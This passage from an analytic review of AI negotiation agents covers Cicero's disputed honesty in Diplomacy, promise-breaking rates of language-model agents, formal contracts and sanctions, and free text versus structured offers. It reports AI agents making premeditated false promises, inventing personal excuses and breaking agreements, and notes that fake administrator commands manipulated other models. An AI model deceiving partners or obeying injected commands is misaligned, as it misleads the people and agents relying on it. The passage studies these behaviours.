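- A player breaks a commitment if it agrees to a move in a message and that move is missing from its final orders.
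- A player persuades another if the other makes a move that the first suggested and that was not in the other's initial plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. They also broke more commitments, but that comparison is less reliable. Only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real, and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones. It could not detect a betrayed alliance if the players had never named a move, and its count included honest changes of plan.

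The human players, however, marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from people. But they were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies in 2,276 messages between humans. They also lied more to Cicero, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it, compared with 2 per cent of those to people. Unlike the league players of 2022, they knew that programs were in the game.

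Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would be expected to win about 14 games if all the players were equally good. Its advantage was clear, but smaller than the raw count suggests. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, credits its knowledge of the game, saying in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make".

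Copies of Cicero played another 180 games among themselves. Three of the seven copies could communicate, using either full English, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. Copies limited to messages about game actions did best, but their estimated gain over those sending random messages was only 0.2 supply centres, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. Cicero rarely persuades other copies of itself, so these games are weak evidence of the value of talking to people.

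### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained its intent model on turns that seemed truthful, and Cicero wrote each message from the moves it planned to make. They acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its plans.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject this description and call Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned the attack before making the false promise, so it can't have simply changed its mind.

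The order of events is strong evidence that the promise was false when Cicero made it, but which part of the system was responsible is less clear. A promise to defend England if someone invades is conditional, and an intent lists only moves. The language model had learned from people, who often hide their plans from an enemy, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that hostile intents were sometimes unlike its training data. The filter for contradictions missed about a third of them.

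The third filter may have made things worse, because it favours messages that lead the recipient to make moves that suit Cicero's plan. If Cicero is about to attack, a reassuring message can leave the victim undefended and so score higher than a frank one. The system can therefore select misleading messages even though no component was designed to produce them. The published conversation does not show whether this happened in the North Sea case, but a log of the intents and rejected messages might.

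Park and colleagues would still count the result as deception. Their definition requires a systematic pattern of creating false beliefs to achieve some goal other than the truth, and does not require the program to have beliefs of its own. This definition is sensible for anyone dealing with such an agent, since England loses the same provinces either way. But they give examples without a rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures suggest that Cicero broke its word less often than people did, which fits "largely honest" by the standards of Diplomacy. The figures don't support the stronger claim, which Park and colleagues quote from one of the developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally, and nothing in the planner's formula rules out intentional backstabbing.

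In another of their examples, which did not involve moves, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues knew that the model invented details about its personal life because people often mention theirs during games, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. An intent could not prevent such a reply, because it contains no information about why a player was away. Similarly, a sales agent's formal layer that covers only price and delivery would not prevent false claims about the product's quality in its messages.

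Later accounts often leave out these distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the charge of premeditated deception as fact. USC ICT's *Meta’s algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game* describes Cicero as having learned on its own to balance deception and honesty, although its developers had deliberately tied its messages to its plans.

### Diplomacy agents built on general language models

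Cicero needed a special dialogue model, a planner and a large collection of human games. More recently, researchers have let general-purpose models play directly. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. The models exchange free messages and then submit orders in standard notation. The design has two channels, but no intent connects a model's messages to its orders.

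To see whether the models kept their promises, the researchers used one copy of GPT-4o to find promises in the messages and another to compare them with the models' next orders. They tracked four models over eight games each. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2, and depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Promise broken | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
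|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| To stay neutral | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| To attack together | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| To support a unit | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

These rates are far higher than Cicero's, but Duffy and colleagues divide by the number of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by all messages, most of which contain no promise.

Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a correct order for the right unit. Across the models tested, the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders, and support orders were often invalid. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and they were also imperfect. Three GPT-4o judges agreed on 84 per cent of a sample of 50 messages, which shows they were fairly consistent but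 not necessarily right. A layer like Cicero's could prevent some of the models' mistakes, since a model that writes its message from a legal order is less likely to promise an impossible one.

Negotiation did not always help the stronger models. When neither could send messages, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points; scores in the full game averaged around 41. With messages, its lead fell to 0.65, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also found that negotiation often had counterintuitive effects on strong planners such as OpenAI's o1. In the same tests, another language model rated more than 98 per cent of messages as matching the sender's stated objectives. But a message can match those objectives and still contain a promise that the agent breaks.

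Free messages also gave the models a way to manipulate each other. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power was Turkey's enemy and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies worked in 11 per cent of attempts, and fake administrator commands to obey Turkey worked in 31 per cent. All the targets ran on Mistral Small, so other models may resist better. Cicero also reads messages, but they affect its orders only by changing the moves it predicts, and its planner can reject a request that would leave Cicero exposed.

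*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's model for valuing positions to protect the recipient of a proposal. It applies the model to the proposed moves to look for likely deception. This kind of check requires proposals that name actual moves.

Players don't always name their planned moves in their messages. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points for holding supply centres without building armies, and several players can do well at once. Its agents exchange five rounds of messages before each set of orders but don't explicitly state the details of those orders. An observer would therefore have trouble using Wongkamjan and colleagues' method to tell whether the agents kept their word.

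Training might make the messages more specific. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses, not findings, about how agents' writing changes during training, including that they more often offer a specific concession in return for a specific commitment. Even if this is right, clearer wording would only make a broken promise easier to identify, because the other player would still have no way to enforce it.

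## Does removing free text worsen the deals?

The MIT competition had no sessions without text, but other researchers have run the same bargaining problem with and without words, using both people and language models. Removing words usually led to somewhat fewer deals, though the drop was small for most of the models.

### A house sale by numbers and by speech

In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) asked people in university behavioural labs to bargain over a house listed at $240,000. Both sides saw the same description and the prices of comparable homes. The buyer privately valued the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, so a deal created a $10,000 surplus. Participants earned a bonus that depended on the price, and no bonus if they failed to agree.

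Each person bargained twice, in the same role but with a new partner. In one round, the pair used an online chat that allowed only numbers, and each person could accept the last offer or counter it. In the other, they talked over Zoom with their cameras off. Anyone who disclosed their private value forfeited their earnings. The researchers varied which format came first and found no effect of the order.

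| | Numbers only | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 230 | 178 |
| Sessions with agreement | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| Average price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of price | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| New offers per session | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Repeated offers per session | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Duration | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

Price was the only issue, so every deal created the full $10,000 surplus, and efficiency equalled the agreement rate. Pairs who could only send numbers lost 10 per cent of the surplus, while pairs who talked lost 2.8 per cent.

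The average prices were almost identical, but individual deals varied much more without speech. If every price had been between $225,000 and $235,000, the standard deviation could not have exceeded $5,000. It did, so some of the numeric pairs must have agreed on a price outside that range, where one side would have done better to walk away.

Speech let people give a reason for a number. In one transcript, the buyer suggests about $218,000 and points to other houses in the area, and the seller responds by mentioning the two fireplaces and the large kitchen. In the numeric chat, the same offer could be an honest estimate or an opening bluff. Consecutive offers came within $5,000 of each other after six new offers when people talked, compared with more than 40 without speech.

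The repeated offers are weaker evidence. A person in the numeric chat who didn't want to accept had to send a number, so repeating their last offer was the only way to refuse without conceding. A reject button might have removed many of these repeats.

Heddaya and colleagues also tried to predict from the conversations whether the price would end above or below $230,000. Sellers who asked questions early tended to get a better price, as did buyers who followed an offer with a comparison to another house. But among the models that weren't given the offers, the best was right only 63 per cent of the time, on 119 sessions, and the researchers treat these patterns as exploratory.

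The experiment compares a numeric chat with spoken calls, but agents normally exchange written text. People on a call can hear hesitation, interrupt each other and take turns faster, at about 13 seconds per turn compared with 29 in the numeric chat. Any of this could help them agree even if the words added little. A third group that typed its messages would have separated the effect of language from the effect of a live voice.

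### The same sale between language models

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) repeated the house sale with four OpenAI models, with the same model playing buyer and seller. They compared numeric offers with written conversation, running 100 sessions per model. The table shows the median prices alongside the human results.

| Negotiators | Numbers only | With language |
|---|---|---|
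| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,000 | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,000 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

The largest price change from removing free text was $500, or 5 per cent of the surplus. Prices barely moved because the buyers fixed on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, whether or not they could write free text. Some sellers also revealed their limit early, against their instructions. With two of the models, the median session ended at exactly $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus.

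Shah and colleagues see this as a failure to reason about the other side, but the buyers may have been following instructions. The prompts they print for another set of scenarios include the instruction "Your target price is $225,000, but you cannot pay more than $235,000." If the main experiment used similar wording, a buyer would aim for $225,000 through either channel.

Those further scenarios show how much the prompt can matter. They varied the bargaining power of one or both sides, for example by making the seller desperate to sell. When the prompt included details of the house and the prices of nearby homes, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was between $230,000 and $233,800 in all six scenarios. Without these details, it was $225,000 in all six. A paragraph of background raised this model's price by at least $5,000, while a text channel didn't change it in the main experiment.

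Comparing median prices would also miss the effect that speech had on people. It changed how often they agreed and how many made extreme deals, but their median price was the same in both channels. The published comparison of the models covers prices and the pattern of concessions but not agreement rates. The models took slightly fewer turns without language, typically about five instead of five or six.

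In the paper's summary of the human sessions, the middle half of prices in the numeric sessions spans $900 or less. If that is right, a few extreme deals caused most of the spread in the original experiment. But the summary lists about five turns per numeric session, while Heddaya and colleagues counted 29, so the two may not measure the same thing.

### Nine models and a supply contract

The largest test comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, in which Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had nine models bargain over a supply contract. The contract has two terms, the quantity q and the total payment T. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Demand D averages 80 units in a strong market and 40 in a weak one. The buyer knows which market it faces, and the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Their profits are

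buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T
seller: T − 30q,

where E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell.

The payment cancels out when the two profits are added, as the price did in the delivery example, so the surplus depends only on the quantity. An extra unit costs 30 and brings in 60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units in the strong market, for a surplus of about 2,161, and 40 in the weak one, for a surplus of about 961. Unlike the two sides in the house sale, these agents can reach a deal and still lose much of the surplus. A compromise of 60 units would capture only 83 per cent of it in the strong market and 62 per cent in the weak one.

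Liang and Xu compare the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly from the other's offers. A buyer in a strong market has a reason to pretend that its market is weak, because the seller would then expect less money. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first proposes a contract that only the strong-market buyer will accept, and the weak-market buyer makes a counter-offer in the second round. A buyer who moves first makes an offer that reveals its market, and the seller accepts. Rational players would need 1.25 rounds on average and lose almost none of the surplus to inefficient quantities.

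Each model bargained against itself in 240 sessions with messages and 240 without. The sessions lasted up to ten rounds and covered both markets, both choices of which side moved first, and four combinations of rates at which payoffs shrank with delay. Agents in both conditions made formal offers that gave a numerical quantity and payment, so the experiment compares formal offers plus messages with formal offers alone, and doesn't test free text on its own.

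| Models | Agreement: with messages / without | Efficiency: with messages / without | Efficiency lost, in points | Rounds: with messages / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% / 100% | 98.9% / 98.3% | 0.6 | 3.25 / 3.23 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% / 98.8% | 96.4% / 92.5% | 3.9 | 2.93 / 3.39 |
| Baseline | 96.8% / 90.6% | 91.0% / 87.7% | 3.3 | 2.75 / 2.81 |
| All | 98.9% / 96.4% | 95.4% / 92.8% | 2.6 | 2.98 / 3.15 |

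All three overall differences are statistically significant and favour messages. Efficiency counts a failed session as zero, so dividing it by the agreement rate gives the average efficiency of completed deals. That average is 96.5 per cent with messages and 96.3 per cent without. Overall, removing messages made agents more likely to end with no deal but hardly changed the quality of the deals they made.

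Misread contracts are unlikely to explain the gap. In the sessions with messages, a language model read the final terms from the conversation. When Liang and Xu had a second model reread a sample, the two models agreed on the quantity in all 276 deals that both confirmed and on the payment in all but one. In that deal, an agent had put a price per unit in the field for the total payment.

### Two models account for most of the loss

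The results for individual models show a different pattern from the tier averages. In this table, the buyer's share is its share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Model | Efficiency: with messages / without | Buyer's share: with messages / without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% / 97.0% | 37.9% / 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.0% / 92.9% | 41.9% / 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% / 74.7% | 39.8% / 64.1% |
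| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.8% / 100.0% | 53.9% / 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% / 98.9% | 51.4% / 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7% / 97.1% | 44.3% / 41.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 98.7% / 97.9% | 91.4% / 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.1% / 85.7% | 66.8% / 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.8% / 91.4% | 52.7% / 50.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B each lost about 10 points of efficiency without messages. Together they account for nearly nine-tenths of the total loss, and the other seven models lost less than half a point on average. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the weakest models in the group, did slightly better without messages, so capability alone doesn't explain which models did worse without them.

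GPT-5-mini instead took longer to reach deals without messages, averaging 3.63 rounds, up from 2.43. If payoffs shrink by 10 per cent per round, the 1.2 extra rounds reduce the surplus by about 12 per cent, far more than the one percentage point of efficiency it lost on quantity. But a round between programs takes seconds, so the extra rounds matter only if something slower happens between offers, such as a person approving each one.

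Removing messages also changed how buyers and sellers split the surplus, in opposite directions for different providers. The buyer's share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 24 for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 5.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and almost 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The changes for the other five models were too small or uncertain to detect. Across all nine models, the buyer's share rose only from 53.5 to 54.8 per cent, so the average hides the larger changes for individual models.

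These shifts suggest that sellers benefited more than buyers from writing messages on the two smaller OpenAI models, while buyers benefited more on the two Gemini models. An operator who bans messages from a marketplace may therefore favour one side unintentionally. The operator couldn't predict which side from these figures, because each model bargained only against itself. Liang and Xu also paired flagship models from different providers, but only in negotiations that allowed messages.

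The figure for GPT-4o-mini also needs careful interpretation because many of its deals lost money for one side. A buyer's share of the surplus means little when the seller has sold below cost.

### Losing money with and without words

The prompts told agents not to accept a contract that would lose them money. Even with messages, 19.2 per cent of the baseline models' deals lost money for at least one side, compared with 0.6 per cent for the mid-tier models and none for the flagships. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 36.2 per cent.

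In one session, a weak-market buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left it a small profit. Its expected revenue was about 2,161, so it stood to lose 239. In another, a seller offered 45 units for 900, although they cost 1,350 to make, and told the buyer that the price "respects your budget while also ensuring I cover my costs".

A simple price check would have stopped the second offer. To stop the first, a program would also need the buyer's demand forecast, which the buyer's firm would have. The comparison of the two channels doesn't include how often deals lost money without messages, so it doesn't show whether the text made these errors more common.

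### Does filling in a form impair reasoning?

Restricting what a model can send to the other side often also restricts what it can write for itself. A language model produces its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and what it has already written can help with what comes next. A seller that first writes "45 × 30 = 1,350" is less likely to ask for 900. If it must fill in the payment field first, it has to get the number right without writing out the calculation.

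Developers often enforce a format with constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token that would break the format. In a number field, the model can enter digits but can't write out a calculation. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that constrained decoding harms small models the most, because they need to write out intermediate steps and the format takes up more of their limited capacity. A bargaining agent's offer of 900 for 45 units could therefore pass every format check even if the amount is wrong.

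*The Format Tax* (2026) reports that asking for structured output made most of the open-weight models it tested less accurate, with or without constrained decoding. Recent closed models appear largely unaffected. Letting a model reason freely before it produced the structured output recovered most of the lost accuracy.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) disputes part of this account. It argues that enforcing a format should do no harm when the prompt already asks for that format, because the program then blocks only invalid answers. In its tests under those conditions, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding. But it also finds that models can reason worse inside a JSON template than in free text. The two papers disagree about whether enforcing the format does harm, but both support letting the model reason before it fills in the form.

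The prompts printed in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead put the private reasoning after the quantity, the payment and the message. Seven of the nine models can reason internally before they answer, so the order may have little effect on them. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, cannot, and they made nearly all of the loss-making deals. They are also the oldest models in the group, so the order of the fields may not be the cause. Moving the reasoning to the top would be an easy way to test this.

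Format can't explain the whole effect of removing messages. Qwen3-32B lost the most efficiency even though it can reason internally, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can't, lost none. None of the three papers on format tested bargaining, but they do show that a designer who bans messages between agents has no reason to ban private notes like those NegoMate kept in the MIT competition.

### Results from other games

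The value of messages also depends on the game. *GLEE* (2024) compares language models with and without free messages in three families of economic games. When the agents divided a sum of money, messages improved both efficiency and fairness. When a buyer and a seller bargained over a price, messages made the outcome fairer but didn't affect efficiency. In persuasion games, where a seller tries to convince a buyer that a product is good, messages reduced both efficiency and fairness.

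The suggested explanation for the last result is that buyers can learn product quality over time. A seller can earn trust by recommending only good products, and free text may just add noise. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the view that words help most when they carry information the other side can't get from offers or past behaviour.

Agents also need a shared language before words can help them. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) trained self-interested agents from scratch to divide a set of items. Agents that exchanged formal proposals learned to divide the items fairly, while those that exchanged symbols with no fixed meaning didn't negotiate well and mostly sent the same symbol repeatedly. Today's language models start with a human language, so the result matters mainly where joint training could make that language drift.

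### What these tests leave out

In these comparisons between offers and words, as in the MIT competition, the experimenters chose the issues in advance, so an agent gained nothing by thinking of another. The comparisons therefore can't show what free text adds when the designer has left out a term that matters.

Removing free text could worsen deals more than the supply-chain result suggests if the form leaves out an important term. The supply-chain agents lost less than 3 points without messages, but the parties in the delivery example lose 8 of a possible 43, or 19 per cent, because the form has no field for the repeat order. That example is invented, and nobody has measured how often real forms leave out a term that matters this much.

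Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, but repeating the test with them would mostly confirm that it is too easy, since the flagship models already reached 98.3 per cent efficiency without messages. A harder test could show whether better models also make better use of language.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would include a valuable term that the form may or may not cover. Suppose the buyer's private instructions mention that it could place a repeat order, and the seller's say what such an order would be worth. In half of the sessions the form has a field for it, and in the other half it doesn't. The experimenters would then compare four channels:

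- Formal offers only.
- Formal offers with free messages.
- Formal offers with irrelevant messages copied from other sessions, to check whether any benefit comes from the content.
- Formal offers with a command that lets an agent propose a new field, which becomes part of the form if the other side accepts its definition.

Every agent would reason privately before making an offer, so that a ban on messages wouldn't also take away its working.

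When the form has a field for the repeat order, all four groups can reach 43, so any difference between them shows how much free text helps with terms already on the form. Without that field, agents limited to formal offers can't exceed 35. If agents with free messages found the repeat order in half of their sessions, they could average at most 39. If agents that can add a field did just as well, the benefit would come from being able to add terms, which a designer could allow without free text.

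The experimenters should score each session twice, because a repeat order that exists only in a message isn't binding. The first score would assume that both sides keep every promise, and the second that they keep only the terms in the binding fields. A deal that depends on an unenforced repeat order would score 43 on the first and 35 on the second. Some sessions should also have no hidden term, to show how often free text leads agents to waste rounds on worthless extras or talk each other into bad deals.

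The experimenters would need about 570 sessions per channel to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap in agreement rates as small as the one between 98.9 and 96.4 per cent. They should also pair models from different providers, with each model playing both roles, since firms that bargain with each other will often use different models.

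## Are formal agreements kept?

A formal agreement settles what each side has promised, but a seller that has accepted "one week, 80" can still deliver late. Whether it does depends on what it gains from the delay and what happens to it afterwards. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested this with Diplomacy agents that agreed on formal contracts. They first made the contracts impossible to break, then let agents break them freely, and finally had other agents punish those that broke them.

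The agents were neural networks that could not write text. They had learned No-Press Diplomacy by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, and the researchers added a procedure for negotiating.

### Contracts as restrictions on moves

Let Aᵢ be the set of moves open to player i this turn, where a move means a full set of orders for all its units. A contract between players i and j is a pair

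D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), with Rᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ and Rⱼ ⊆ Aⱼ.

Player i keeps the contract if its move is in Rᵢ and breaks it otherwise. The contracts in the study covered only the coming turn.

Restrictions vary in how much choice they leave a player. In one illustration, the Red player must send its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and may not send its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy, but it can order its other units freely. In the tightest contracts, Rᵢ contains a single move.

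The researchers made contracts binding by removing the forbidden moves from the agent's choices. An agent's policy gives each move a probability. The program sets the probability of every move outside Rᵢ to zero and divides the others by their total, so that they again add up to 1. Suppose Germany has a 50 per cent chance of holding its position, a 30 per cent chance of supporting France and a 20 per cent chance of attacking France. If a contract rules out the attack, the chance of holding rises to 62.5 per cent and the chance of supporting France rises to 37.5 per cent.

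Agents cannot breach an agreement under this arrangement, so nobody has to detect or punish breaches. However, only someone who controls all the agents can use it.

### Two protocols and a rule for choosing deals

The simpler protocol, Mutual Proposal, allows one possible contract between each pair of players. In the Diplomacy experiments, this is a peace contract that forbids each player from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, or helping another unit do either. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without peace and proposes the contract if it expects to do better with it. The contract takes effect only if both propose it. An agent can be at peace with several players at once and must then obey the restrictions of every contract.

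Under the richer protocol, Propose-Choose, each agent can propose one contract to each of the other players, and each contract specifies the orders for every unit on both sides. Each agent then chooses one contract from those it has sent or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so an agent that receives a proposal mostly benefiting its sender will probably choose a better one from somebody else.

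To find proposals that others would choose, the agents used the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived from a short list of fairness conditions. It picks the deal that maximises

(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two sides' utilities under the deal and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are what they would get without it. Deals that leave either side worse off don't count. In Diplomacy, utility is the estimated chance of winning. Suppose France and Germany each have a 15 per cent chance without a deal and are considering three contracts.

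| France's chance | Germany's chance | Product of gains | Product if Germany could get 17% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 5 × 1 = 5 | Germany refuses |
| 18% | 18% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 17% | 19% | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The rule picks the even contract at first. If Germany could reach 17 per cent by dealing with England instead, the rule picks the contract that gives Germany more.

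The agents could only approximate this rule because a player may have from 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal moves in a turn. They sampled promising moves, simulated the results and estimated what each side might get from other partners.

### Results with binding contracts

Kramár and colleagues put between one and six negotiating agents in each seven-player game and filled the other seats with silent agents built on the same underlying networks. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with the peace contract. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each had more partners to deal with.

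It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the protocol, because the contracts differ too. Mutual Proposal's peace contract only forbids attacks, while a Propose-Choose contract can coordinate a joint attack. The researchers note that Mutual Proposal might do better with a different contract.

### When breaking a contract was free

The researchers then let some agents ignore their contracts. A "simple deviator" agreed to contracts and then chose its move as if it had agreed to nothing. A "conditional deviator" assumed its partner would keep the contract, simulated several moves of its own, including forbidden ones, and played the one with the best expected result.

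Even the simple deviators won significantly more often than agents that always kept their contracts. The conditional deviators won two to three times as often.

A precise contract is especially useful to a conditional deviator because, under Propose-Choose, it lists every order the partner will give. If Germany has agreed to move its army out of Munich, France knows that Munich will be empty and can plan to take it. France would have learned much less from a vague promise of friendship. Exact terms can therefore make the honest side easier to exploit when nothing enforces the agreement.

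### How the sanctions worked

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Both began by keeping every contract and changed their behaviour only towards a player that had broken a contract with them. The first kind of agent, the Binary Negotiator, refused to deal with the offender for the rest of the game. The second, the Sanctioning Agent, also tried to make the offender lose. Instead of maximising its own chance of winning, Vᵢ, it maximised

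Vᵢ − α × Vⱼ,

where Vⱼ is the offender's chance. The researchers set α to 1, so the agent cared as much about lowering the offender's chance as about raising its own.

Suppose one move leaves both players with a 20 per cent chance, and another leaves the sanctioning agent with 18 per cent and the offender with 10 per cent. The first move scores 0 and the second scores 8 points, so the agent chooses the second, giving up 2 points of its own chance to lower the offender's by 10.

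Refusing to deal with deviators reduced their advantage and sometimes reversed it. Actively punishing them worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

The conditional deviator was an easy target because it broke contracts for even a slight gain and so was punished early. The researchers therefore built a "learned deviator" that broke a contract only when the immediate gain was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. They tuned both thresholds in games against six sanctioning agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each setting.

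| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the learned deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Its advantage in wins over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Its win rate in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is tiny. If every game has one winner, 1.7 per cent more wins means winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3.

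The agent kept about 99.8% of its contracts, but that rate makes it look safer than it was, because it chose to break contracts when doing so helped it most. It won more than half of the games in which it broke one, though it was probably already ahead in many of them, since it waited until its opponents were weak.

### Why the punishment might not last

Sanctions deter a breach only if the offender still has something to lose. They have little deterrent effect near the end of a game, or once the other players are too weak to hurt the offender.

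Punishing also lowers the punisher's own score. In the example above, the sanctioning agent loses 2 points and the offender loses 10. If the game must have a winner, the other five players share those 12 points without doing anything. An agent that kept learning could find that it does better by leaving a breach unpunished. It might also find that it gains by breaking its own contracts, which the sanctioning agents never did in the main experiments.

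Kramár and colleagues examined both incentives and concluded that a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium. They had fixed the sanctioning rule in advance, so the agents kept punishing even when it hurt them. If breaches became common, punishing would hurt the agents more, giving them more reason to stop. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, keeping reputations or relying on something like a court could help.

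### Could agents punish broken promises in free text?

The sanctioning agents decided whether a partner had broken its contract by checking whether its revealed move was in the agreed set, which required no interpretation. Other players couldn't check Cicero this way because they couldn't see its intents.

With free text, an agent first has to work out what its partner promised. The program that Wongkamjan and colleagues used to find broken commitments raised so many false alarms that an agent relying on it would often punish an honest partner.

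Even a much more accurate reader could cause trouble if one breach is punished for the rest of the game. Suppose it misjudges 1 per cent of kept promises as broken, and an honest player makes 50 promises. The chance that it wrongly accuses the player at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A player that may be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest. A shorter punishment would do less harm after a mistake but would also deter less.

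Agents that expect punishment would also have a reason to be vague. It's hard to show that France broke "I'll help you in the south", because that promise doesn't name a move the way "I'll support Munich to Burgundy" does. Other players could respond by ignoring such promises, or by asking for a specific move before relying on them. Either response would move them back towards formal terms.

Language models interpret promises more accurately than older programs did, so their error rate may become acceptable for simple agreements. A recent experiment tested this in a game where agents could write the same kind of deal in code or ordinary language.

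### The same deal in code and in words

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents cross a four-by-four board. Moving onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and both also have a few green chips for the start and finish squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over; otherwise it scores nothing.

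In the main version, players can promise to pay chips for each other's future moves, but nothing forces them to do so. Without contracts, the six models failed to keep an average of 32 per cent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen3 model. Some failures happened because the player could not pay, for example after running out of the right chips.

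The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. With a code contract, a language model turned the agreed terms into a list of squares showing who would pay for whom, and both players had to accept the list. The game made each transfer automatically and gave a score of zero to any player that couldn't pay. With a natural-language contract, the conversation itself was the agreement. A language model acting as judge read it at every turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move.

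| | No contract | Code | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players finish when each needs the other's help | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Combined score, as a share of the maximum, on all boards | 77% | 89% | 75% |

The judge seems not to have caused the poor result for natural language. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved under a contract, and in all three it confused nearby squares. This count excludes any moves the judge wrongly refused. But agents used the two kinds of contract to cover about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game.

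The agents behaved differently afterwards depending on whether their contract was in code or natural language. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, the contracts usually didn't cover quite enough squares, so the agents had to make further arrangements. They proposed 3.0 of these per game with code and 1.4 with natural language. When they refused to make one, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time with natural language and 74 per cent with code. Agents with natural-language contracts seem to have thought that their conversation had settled more than it had.

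The code contract also added a step in which both players saw and accepted a short list of the terms. The list may have shown them what was missing, and if so, a plain-English summary that both had to accept might have helped as much. Separating the two explanations would require a third condition with such a summary.

The evidence has other limits. Each model played only against itself, usually once per board, and the models date from 2025. The promises were also unusually easy to judge because they concerned numbered squares.

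### Breach by language-model agents

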